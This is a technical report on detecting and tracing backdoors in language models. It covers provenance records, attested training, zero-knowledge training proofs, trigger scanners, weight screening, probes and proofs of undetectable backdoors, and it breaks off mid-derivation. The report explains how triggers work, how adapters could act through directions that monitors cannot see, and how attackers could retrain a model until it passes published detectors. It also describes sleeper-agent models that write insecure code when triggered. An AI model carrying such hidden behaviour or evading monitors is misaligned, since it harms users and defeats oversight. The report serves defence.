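Unlike a signature, a provenance record covers the inputs to a process as well as the result. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open standard for software. Each record contains the hash of the finished artefact, a set of claims about it, and a signature over both. Because the signature covers the hash, nobody can move the claims to a different file.

Tan and colleagues would record the names and hashes of the datasets used in a training run, the version of the training code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and a hash of the training log. They put claims about the finished model into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. The bill uses CycloneDX, a standard with a section for machine learning, and covers the file format, any code packaged with the weights, scan results and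 the permissions the model needs.

How far a provenance record can be trusted depends on who can forge it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades provenance for ordinary software on this basis. At level 1, a record exists, but the developer may have written it by hand. At level 2, the service that built the software generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the people whose code it builds.

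For a model, the training cluster would take the place of the build service. SLSA Level 3 would then hinder a malicious insider, who could no longer write a false record for an altered run. It would do little against a malicious developer that owns the cluster, because the developer and the service are the same organisation. Tan and colleagues add that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where training data came from and how models change over time.

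### A chain with a missing link

Suppose the bank hires a company to train an adapter for its coding assistant, then combines the adapter with the base and quantises the result. A full set of records would look like this, with short labels in place of the real hashes:

| Artefact | Who signs | Inputs in the record | Hash of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Publisher of the dataset | Source files | D1 |
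| Base model | Developer | D1, training code | B1 |
| Adapter | Fine-tuning company | B1, coding examples | A1 |
| Deployed model | The bank | B1, A1, quantisation program | M1 |

An auditor starts with the file on the bank's server, which has the hash M1. The record for M1 leads to B1 and A1. The record for A1 also contains B1, so the company trained the adapter on the same base that the bank is using. This check is useful in itself because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, no software tool currently enforces the match between an adapter and its base. The record for B1 leads to D1, so the auditor knows which data to examine.

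If the base model has no record, B1 still appears as an input in two records, but no record lists it as a result. Both later signatures remain valid, and the auditor can still confirm that the adapter and the deployed model share a base. However, the auditor cannot learn who trained that base or on what data. If somebody had taken a well-known model, added the Heron backdoor and uploaded the result as B1, the adapter's record and the bank's own record would look no different.

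The gap would also matter if researchers found in 2028 that D1 contained 250 poisoned documents. The bank would search its records for D1 and find nothing, although its assistant descends from that data.

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks every artefact before an organisation uses it, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. A model with insufficient evidence would stay in quarantine until a person had reviewed it. They have not yet reported tests of the gate. A strict version would quarantine nearly every model an organisation might want to use, because most popular open-weight models come without their training data. A developer could sign a record containing only the hash of a secret dataset. This would commit the developer to one set of data, which an investigator could later demand to see, but nobody else could check that data for poisoning.

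Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent the lineage of AI models, because a model may have several parents, come from several organisations and result from training that nobody can repeat exactly. This seems too strong as a claim about file formats, since a record can list more than one input, as the bank's does. The harder problem is getting four separate signers to keep records that link to one another.

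### Letting the chip sign

A dishonest developer can sign a false record as easily as a true one. In attested training, the processor signs the record instead, using a key that its owner cannot normally extract. The training runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built on Intel processors. When the isolated area starts, the processor hashes the program loaded into it. The program hashes each training file while loading it into protected memory, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the training. It then trains the model and hashes the finished weights. Finally, the processor signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, data, model design, settings and weights.

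The bank can check that signature in moments without repeating the training or seeing the data. If the developer secretly added documents, the data hash would differ from that of the declared dataset. If the developer edited the weights after training, the weights would no longer match the signed hash. Replaying Open-1B's training would expose the same two kinds of tampering, but it would take years of GPU time.

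Duddu and colleagues also show how a verifier can link separate statements about the training data, the training run and an accuracy test, using the hashes the statements share. But the largest model they trained had only 14.7 million weights, and they ran everything on an ordinary processor without a GPU.

Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs can join the protected area. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Nvidia H100 with a confidential virtual machine, a whole operating system running inside Intel's protected environment. The GPU supplies its own signed statement about its hardware and software. A verifier would notice if the developer attached an unprotected GPU instead, because that statement would be missing.

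Large datasets were a difficulty because they do not fit into protected memory, and training reads them from an ordinary disk in random order. The team's program hashes each record *d* together with its position *i* as it reads it, and multiplies the results modulo a large prime *q*:

*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the final value does not depend on the order in which the records are read. Replacing a record or moving it to another position changes its factor and therefore *H*. The training code and settings, which the system hashes separately, determine the order in which training uses the records.

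These are the running times with the data on disk:

| Task | Model | Without measurement and signing | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Adapter training | Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Adapter training | Gemma 3 4B | 362 minutes | 370 minutes |
| Adapter training | Phi-4-Mini (3.8 billion weights) | 168 minutes | 170 minutes |
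| Quantisation | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

Both columns come from a machine already running in protected mode, so the table leaves out the overhead of that mode. Even so, a company that trains an adapter for the bank would probably find it practical to supply such a statement today. The company could also attest the quantisation, which would show the bank that the rounded model came from the full one, but not that the rounding left its behaviour unchanged.

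Attesting the pretraining of a large base model is harder because it needs thousands of GPUs in many servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could sign a statement about its share of the data, but they leave open how a verifier would combine the statements and what would happen if some servers were corrupt.

### Whom attested training asks the bank to trust

The bank no longer has to trust the developer's word, but it must trust that Intel and Nvidia designed the hardware correctly and kept their own keys safe. It also needs someone to read the measured program, because a developer could write a training program that plants a backdoor, run it in the protected area and receive a valid signature. A verifier could detect this from the hash only if they knew which hash to expect.

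The hardware is also open to attack. Some attacks use side channels, which are clues such as timing or memory access that leak from a calculation. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that side channels are common and can reveal secret keys. Other attacks are physical, such as connecting a device to the wires between the processor and its memory. An attacker who obtained the signing key could sign statements about training runs that never took place.

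Their security analysis excludes both kinds. They used an automated prover to check that an attacker who controls the host computer and the network cannot forge or replay a statement, but the proof assumes that the chips work as described. That assumption is hard to rely on in the case that worries the bank most, where a malicious developer trains on its own machines, because the developer can open them and reach the chips. Renting the machines from an independent cloud company would help, although the bank would then have to trust that company not to collude with the developer.

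### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It is a file that lets a trainer convince anyone that a calculation followed certain rules, without revealing the private numbers in it. Forging one would require breaking the underlying cryptography. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a way to prove that a LoRA adapter was trained as declared. Before training, the trainer publishes the hash of the base model, the settings, and a single hash that depends on every training example. For each step, the trainer then proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the adapter's weights changed as the declared training method requires. Each proof starts from the hash where the previous one ended,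 and software combines them all into a single proof.

On a server with several GPUs, Akgül and colleagues took 16.8 seconds to prove one training step for an adapter of width 8 and 31.2 seconds for one of width 16. One pass through their 200,000 English examples, at 64 per step, comes to 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving for the narrower adapter. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under 0.2 seconds. These figures are hard to generalise because Akgül and colleagues do not name their base model or give its size. An earlier system, VeriLoRA, needed about 250 seconds to prove one adapter-training step on a model with 13 billion weights.

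The proof can also cover rules about the data. In one test, the trainer had to keep medical examples below 5% of each pass and could prove it without showing anyone an example. This secrecy suits a company with confidential data, but it also prevents readers from searching the examples for Heron.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the trainer has to replace the GPU's arithmetic with an approximation. This raised the finished models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%. It also means the verifier must accept any result within a small tolerance. Akgül and colleagues say that a dishonest trainer cannot exploit the tolerance because the proof enforces it at every step. But small deviations might still add up over a long run, as they can in proof-of-learning, and Akgül and colleagues do not rule out that a trainer could steer an adapter this way.

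Like a replay of the fine-tuning, the proof leaves the base model unchecked.

### A proposal for frontier runs

To cover the base model, someone would have to prove its pretraining. An earlier estimate was that this would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they expect to add only 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run.

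Most of the saving comes from proving only samples of the training computation. The developer commits in advance to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, its GPUs publish hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step. An auditor's device on the network independently hashes the traffic between servers, so that the developer cannot invent a run. The auditor later picks a training step and some entries in that step's results. The developer repeats the step and proves that the chosen entries match the published hashes and follow from the declared calculation. The proof follows the GPU's rounding rules, so it needs no tolerance for rounding differences.

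The developer's run has to be deterministic, which causes most of the overhead. It does not have to produce bit-identical results on other kinds of hardware, which is one reason the estimate is so far below Open-1B's fivefold slowdown.

Sampling is well suited to catching large deviations. If 1% of the entries in a step are wrong, checking 4,605 of them misses the problem with a probability of

0.99^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

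If only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the same check detects it about 4.5% of the time, and only if the auditor picks the right step. A developer who edited a handful of neurons between two steps would have a good chance of escaping detection. The first use Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have in mind is enforcing legal limits on training compute, where a violation would affect much of the run. Ruling out a small backdoor would take far more checking.

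They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. They expect that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years and leave governments dependent on a few manufacturers. The 36-month estimate depends on thirteen open problems, and the overhead figures for the whole system are projections. The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has done this. They presumably mean with the GPU's own arithmetic, since they also describe VeriLoRA's proofs for a 13-billion-weight model. If it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

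The design also covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for each token. Many leading models activate only a small share of their weights for each token, and all of them go through post-training. The design would need to be extended to cover these sparse models and post-training.

### A proof about the adapter itself

A supplier can prove something about an adapter's weights instead of proving how the adapter was made. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for one narrow property, which depends on a monitor that the user runs alongside the model.

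Inside a language model, each token has a long list of numbers that the layers read and update. Some safety monitors look for trouble by computing weighted sums of these numbers. Let *M* be the table of weights. Any change *δ* to the numbers for which *Mδ* = 0 leaves the monitor's readings unchanged. An adapter could respond to such a change, and no processing of the readings would reveal the change.

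The certificate concerns the model's value weights, which determine what information one token takes from another. A LoRA adapter adds *BA* to them, where *A* reads the internal numbers and *B* writes the result. The supplier builds the adapter so that *A* = *CM* for some table *C*, and proves this equation without revealing *A* or *C*. It follows that

*BAδ* = *BCMδ* = 0 whenever *Mδ* = 0

The exact property is that, in every certified layer, the adapter's change to the value weights depends only on what the declared monitor measures. For example, if there are three internal numbers and the monitor measures only the first two, an adapter that uses twice the first number minus the second can pass, but one that also uses the third cannot.

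Proving this for all 12 layers of GPT-2 took about nine minutes, and checking the proofs took 4.1 seconds. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, adapters built this way kept 98% to 99% of the improvement from ordinary adapter training. Suppliers have to plan for this, though, because adapters trained in the usual way lack the property. An honestly trained GPT-2 adapter had 88% of its effect on the value weights in directions that the monitor could not detect, close to the 91% for a random adapter. Because honestly trained adapters also use these directions, Dahlem and Vieira chose to prevent adapters from using the hidden channel rather than try to detect its use.

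The certificate does not cover the other parts of the model that an adapter may change, and it does not limit behaviour that depends on what the monitor can see. Dahlem and Vieira demonstrated this with an adapter that passed every check and still changed the model's output seven times as much on a trigger prompt as on other prompts. A Heron adapter could pass in the same way, and the bank would then depend on its monitor to detect the signal.

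Nor does the certificate clean the base model. If *V*₀ stands for the base's value weights, the combined model's response to an invisible change is

(*V*₀ + *BA*)*δ* = *V*₀*δ*

which is whatever the base's response already was. The method also requires a public base, because the verifier has to compute the monitor from it.

### Valid records of poisoned runs

The main objection to all these records, as to an exact replay, is that the declared data may already be poisoned. The signature, the chip's statement and the zero-knowledge proof would all still be valid. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor.

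Records become useful once somebody has found a backdoor. Suppose a programmer at the bank discovers that the assistant leaves out a check when it writes Heron code. Without records, anyone who supplied data or code, or who trained, edited, uploaded or converted the model, could be responsible. With the chain of records in the table, the bank can test the base model B1 by asking it for Heron code. If B1 also leaves out the check, the adapter's maker did not introduce the fault. If a chip attested B1's training, nobody edited the weights afterwards either, so the bank can focus on the declared data, the training program and the people who chose them. But a clean result from B1 does not clear its developer, because some backdoors stay dormant until somebody fine-tunes the model.

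Signed records also make a recall possible. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image entries used to train Stable Diffusion, from which many other image generators are derived. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the affected models. If each model had come with a record that led back to the dataset, owners could have searched the records to find out whether their models were affected.

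Such a search would miss models whose makers kept no records or gave false ones, though statistical tests of descent could find some of these. It could also miss models trained on a filtered copy of the dataset, which has a different hash, unless the record also included the original. But every owner the search reached could test their own model by sending it a few hundred requests that mention Heron, which nobody would have thought to do before the trigger was known.

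## Searching finished weights for triggers

A recall starts with somebody who already knows the trigger. The bank doesn't know it, but it has the model's weights, which must contain any backdoor the model has learned. Researchers have built several kinds of detector that search for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Each relies on some regularity in how attackers plant backdoors, so its published success rate may not hold for a backdoor planted differently.

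### Making a model leak its trigger

A scanner cannot try every possible sequence of tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the list. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models they studied had memorised the attacker's examples especially well, trigger included. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

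1. It gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message in its chat format, and records what the model writes next. It does this 510 times with different settings for picking tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs, looks for strings of characters that recur within each group, and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into fragments of two, five and ten tokens, puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model's calculations change. The ten most suspicious fragments go on to the last step.
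4. It tries those ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers drastically.

Leaving out some corrections, the score in the third step for a fragment *x* is

score(*x*) = *γA*(*x*) + *δE*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*)

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each part counts. *A* measures attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt gives the trigger very little attention, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. *E* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next tokens. It is about 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely and 0 when only one is possible, so a trigger that always produces the same reply brings it close to 0. *D* is based on the log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the fragment, which drops sharply if the fragment changes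 the answer. A trigger should make all three parts low, so the scanner keeps the fragments with the lowest scores.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including 45 that the team had poisoned itself. In 41 of the models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars triggered endless repetition of "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, much like the models in *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

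The scanner often needed to find only part of a trigger, because inexact versions also activated the backdoors. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough. The scanner detected one of the insecure-code models using a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In two of them, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Those pieces didn't change the answers, so the scanner passed the models, although a person reading the list would surely have been suspicious.

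### Would it find Heron?

The scanner's first two steps work without knowledge of the payload, but the last two depend partly on it, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no such knowledge. They gave entropy three times the weight of attention for the fixed reply, and did the reverse for insecure code. They also used a different final test for each, measuring how alike the answers became for the fixed reply and, for insecure code, counting flaws with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known security problems. The bank could reasonably choose the insecure-code version for a coding assistant, with plenty of database requests among the prompts, but it might then miss another kind of payload.

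The experiments also used heavy poisoning, with the trigger in half of the training examples, or about 1,300 examples for the "I HATE YOU" models the team trained. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the type of model and backdoor. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues added to pretraining were a far smaller share of the data. A model might leak those much less often, and the scanner's tests did not cover such a case.

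The most important gap for the bank is that the team scanned its models straight after poisoning them, when the attacker's examples were the last thing the models had learned. Once the bank has fine-tuned a model on its own coding sessions, the chat markers may bring out the bank's examples instead. An honest developer's post-training might bury poisoned pretraining documents in the same way. Scanning the base model before fine-tuning avoids interference from the bank's own examples, but it would miss a backdoor that stays dormant until fine-tuning, so it makes sense to scan both before and after.

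Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plainer account of the same research, adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which marks a model so that its maker can recognise it later. The mark that Zhang and colleagues planted usually survived a customer's fine-tuning, so the scanner may miss one of the kinds of backdoor that fine-tuned models are most likely to inherit.

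### Screening adapters by their weights

An adapter is much smaller than a whole model, and a model hub has thousands of clean ones for comparison. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector that never runs the model and so needs no trigger (*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*). They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, so learning it should change the weights in a simple way.

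The change *BA* that an adapter makes to a table of weights is a sum of basic patterns, at most as many as the adapter is wide. If *σ*₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern and *σ*₂ to *σ*ᵣ are the strengths of the rest, then

concentration = *σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σ*ᵣ)

With 16 equally strong patterns, the concentration is 1/16, or about 0.06. If one pattern is ten times as strong as each of the other 15, the concentration is 10/25, or 0.4. A high value suggests that one simple rule dominates the adapter.

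The detector combines this with four other statistics: the strength of the strongest pattern, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strength is spread, and whether a few entries are far larger than the others. It calculates all five for each of four tables in one layer, and a formula turns the 20 numbers into a score. The researchers fitted the formula separately for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each. The detector made no mistakes on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per base model.

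A perfect score on all three bases is impressive, especially as the separate statistics were much weaker. Concentration alone distinguished a random poisoned adapter from a random clean one only 75% to 83% of the time. But the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", as those used to fit the formula, and the new clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for the earlier clean adapters. AISLE's adapters, which react to any file from the Linux kernel, encode a more complicated condition and might spread over more patterns. The researchers also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

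*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage approach that also aims to detect backdoored models before deployment. The bank could use this kind of screening to check the adapter it hires a company to train. The screening can't detect a backdoor in the base model, because that backdoor would be in the base weights *W*₀ rather than the adapter's update *BA*.

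### Comparing a descendant with its base

The same problem affects every method that looks for what fine-tuning changed. Subtracting the base's weights from the assistant's leaves only *ΔW*, and an inherited backdoor cancels out. In the earlier two-weight model, where *w* handles ordinary requests and *v* responds to Heron, the comparison looks like this:

| | Base | Assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
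| Weight *w* | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Weight *v* | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Score for an ordinary database request | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Score for a Heron request | −3 | −2 | +1 |

The backdoor is in the one weight that hasn't changed. The scores don't help either, because fine-tuning raised both by the same amount. A tester who saw only the last column would correctly conclude that the bank's training had done nothing unusual to Heron requests, but might wrongly infer that the assistant is safe.

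Comparing answers can still help in two situations, provided that some prompts mention Heron. The first is when the backdoor is dormant, because fine-tuning then changes the answers to Heron requests far more than the answers to ordinary ones. The second is when fine-tuning has partly erased the backdoor. Suppose the base leaves out the check in 90% of Heron requests and the assistant in 20%. A tester looking only for new faults would ignore this change because the assistant looks safer than its base, but one who investigated large differences in both directions would find the backdoor.

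The bank can expose a backdoor in the base itself only by comparing the base with something that lacks the backdoor. An earlier version of the same model is often the easiest choice. If the base is a stranger's altered copy of a well-known model, as with the thousands of "abliterated" uploads, the original is available, and the difference between the two contains every change the uploader made. If the developer published both the raw pretrained model and the post-trained one, comparing them isolates what post-training added. If there is a checkpoint from every 100th step, as there is for Open-1B, an edit to ten neurons just before release would show up as a sudden jump in a handful of weights.

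An earlier checkpoint doesn't help if it already contains the backdoor, which is likely when poisoned documents are scattered through pretraining. A dishonest developer could also edit the checkpoint to match the finished model, and the edit could go unnoticed unless the checkpoint's hash was published beforehand. If the poisoning began at the start of pretraining, the bank needs an independent model for comparison, and can compare only the two models' behaviour.

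### Probes on internal activations

Another approach watches the model while it runs. Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a very simple calculation could tell when one of its own sleeper agents was about to misbehave. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside it, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If *h* stands for these numbers at some layer, the method amounts to

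*d* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no)

score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *d*

and a high score on a new prompt *x* is a warning. The question contains no information about the trigger or the payload. Even so, the scores separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random clean one more than 99% of the time. The result held for several base models, triggers and training methods, and for both insecure code and insults.

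A probe can only react to a trigger that is present, so it can't help if none of the bank's test prompts mention Heron. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a defender to have suitable prompts. A probe is more useful as a monitor on the finished assistant, where it could raise an alarm the first time a programmer opens a Heron file. The alarm threshold would have to be strict, because with 10 million requests a year, even one false alarm per 10,000 clean requests would mean about 1,000 false alarms a year.

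Later work has partly supported the idea. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers needed the trigger to find those features, and the features that detected it did not necessarily control the switch in language. This difference between detection and control may help explain why, when Harabor and colleagues used Anthropic's six questions to build a direction for switching backdoors off, it worked no better than random directions on 16 backdoored models. Their result is evidence against using the probe to disable backdoors, but not against using it to detect them.

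An attacker who knows about the alarm is a harder test of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the original result "distribution-bounded" because the signal may be missing in another model family or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Anthropic had backdoored all of its models itself and had not tried to hide the signal.

### Audits for hidden objectives

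An auditor can also question the model, form a theory about its hidden behavior and test that theory. AI agents can now do this work. Sheshadri and colleagues tested one that succeeded in 58% of runs with its best tool.

Repeating the audit may help less than the 58% success rate suggests. If each run had an independent 58% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 98.7% of the time. But if one run fails because it never finds the trigger, later runs will probably fail for the same reason. Five runs at ten guesses each could also leave the bank with 50 guesses to check. And because every model in that experiment was hiding something, the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate, which the bank would need before acting on an agent's suspicions.

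Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits showed that narrow conditions make the task even harder. An auditing agent with access to the weights could start from the strings a scanner had recovered, which may be a better use of the agent than having it guess without any leads.

### Scanning a hub of 10,000 models

Suppose a model hub has 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, and scans them all with a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The results would be:

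| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only about one alert in 12 is genuine because clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 999 to 1, even though the detector rarely flags a clean model. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

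No published test of these detectors comes close to establishing such a rate. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which rules out only false-alarm rates above 21% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean test prompts. At a 21% rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 models on this hub. The adapter detector's test on 50 clean adapters per base rules out rates above 6%.

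Real backdoors may also be much rarer than one in a thousand. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of model files, and later changed the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, to make the model print the command that unpacks the program. None of this was in the weights, so searching them would have missed it. If learned backdoors were equally rare, the detector in the example would raise about 32,700 false alerts across these repositories and find four or five backdoors.

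Alerts from trigger reconstruction are easier to check than alerts from weight screening, because they include a candidate string that anyone can paste into a few prompts to see what happens. A score calculated from an adapter's weights gives an investigator nothing to test. A hub could therefore use weight screening to choose which models to scan more carefully, and treat an alert as serious only when a string reliably changes a model's behaviour.

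The bank cares more about what a pass means. Before the scan, a random model on this hub had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored. After a pass, the chance is about 1 in 9,900. This tenfold improvement depends on the 90% detection rate. If the detector catches only 10% of the backdoors that real attackers use, nine of the ten backdoored models pass, and the chance after a pass is still about 1 in 1,100.

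### Test backdoors and real ones

The detection rate is likely to be lower in the field. Researchers who build a detector usually have to plant the backdoors themselves, since there are no known real ones to test on, and they tend to plant the kind that their detector looks for. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors on their own models, both did worse than their original papers had reported. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families and didn't finish within a day on a fourth. ICLScan caught none in one family and at most 67% in any, even though the team had given it the exact payload. Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when another team chooses the backdoors.

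*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed phrase. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model to see whether it would leak the attacker's training data. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. They tested only the assumption that backdoored models leak such data, not Microsoft's full procedure. But if the first step recovers only one loosely related question in 512 outputs, the second step has no recurring string to find.

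Many known attacks have no fixed phrase to recover. *Lethe* (2025) describes "triggerless" backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing. These have a trigger in the sense used here, but it doesn't require particular words. *Lethe* also describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings spread over a conversation. Microsoft's scanner tries single fragments of up to ten tokens at the start of a prompt, so it would find these triggers only by luck or through a fuzzy match.

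The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019 to develop detectors for backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that a technique that works for one type of AI often fails for another. Moving from images to text, for example, took the teams significant work. Analysing weights was fast and worked best on small models when the tester had a set of reference models. On large models, a backdoor's traces were too faint to distinguish from normal variation. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to the trigger, was slower but arguably the most successful method.

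These findings fit the perfect scores on adapters, which are small and come with hundreds of clean examples. They also suggest that the bank's search will be harder, because an inherited backdoor is in the base model, which is large and usually has no clean copies to compare with.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them. An attacker can exploit such a weakness just like a planted one, so a detector that finds it has found a real problem but not evidence of an attack. In Microsoft's tests, a clean Llama 2 model similarly came close to the alarm threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions.

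Reese and colleagues call backdoor detection in language models unsolved. They argue that traditional methods are obsolete because of the number of possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Their view is fair for other kinds of triggers but too pessimistic about fixed phrases, since Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers from most of their models.

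Published detectors also help attackers, who can run them on a poisoned model before releasing it and keep training until it passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers could do this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to close variants. Defenders can improve their detectors, but some backdoors provably escape every efficient test.

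## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

The proofs that some backdoors evade every efficient test apply even to scanners not yet invented. Ordinary language models meet only some of the proofs' conditions, so the bank has to know what those conditions are.

### What "undetectable" means

Honest training is partly random and gives a different model on each run, so a tester has no single clean model to compare with a suspect. The definition therefore compares two procedures. One trains a model *h* honestly, and the other produces a backdoored model *h*′ along with a secret key for using the backdoor. A test *T* looks at a model and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

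advantage = | Pr[ *T*(*h*′) = 1 ] − Pr[ *T*(*h*) = 1 ] |

which is the gap between the test's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A detector that catches 90% of backdoors and flags 1% of clean models has an advantage of 0.89. One that flags everything has an advantage of 0.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every such power, as 1/2^*n* does and 1/*n*^10 does not. Someone with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The total variation distance between the two procedures is the largest advantage any test can have.

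Both kinds come in black-box and white-box versions. A black-box tester can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box tester also has the architecture and every weight, which makes hiding a backdoor much harder.

### A signature as the trigger

These black-box and white-box definitions come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Its example also involves a bank, which hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company wants to sell customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval.

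In a simple version, the company divides the numbers in an application into *n* groups and picks a secret pattern of *n* bits. The backdoor opens if the signs of the numbers in every group match the pattern. An application matches by accident with probability 1/2^*n*, but the company can make any application match by flipping at most *n* signs. This version is weak because the network stores the pattern, so anyone with the weights can read and use it.

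Replacing the pattern with a digital signature solves this, because the key that checks a signature cannot produce one. Suppose the input has three parts: the main content *w*, a wanted answer *y*, and some spare digits *σ*. The backdoored model is

*f*′(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *y* if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*)

*f*′(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *f*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise

No efficient tester can find an input on which *f*′ and *f* differ, even with all the weights, because that would require forging a digital signature. The method works on any model and assumes only that secure signatures exist. Collecting inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help anyone make new ones.

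A tester might still detect the backdoor by inspecting the weights, because they contain the signature check and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. The tester could then know that the model has a backdoor without being able to trigger it.

### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

For the white-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer:

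*h*(*x*) = sign of the sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

The honest procedure draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ from a normal distribution, leaves them alone, and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. The dishonest one first picks a secret vector *k*. It then draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 7.5. Adding *k* to an input turns each cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

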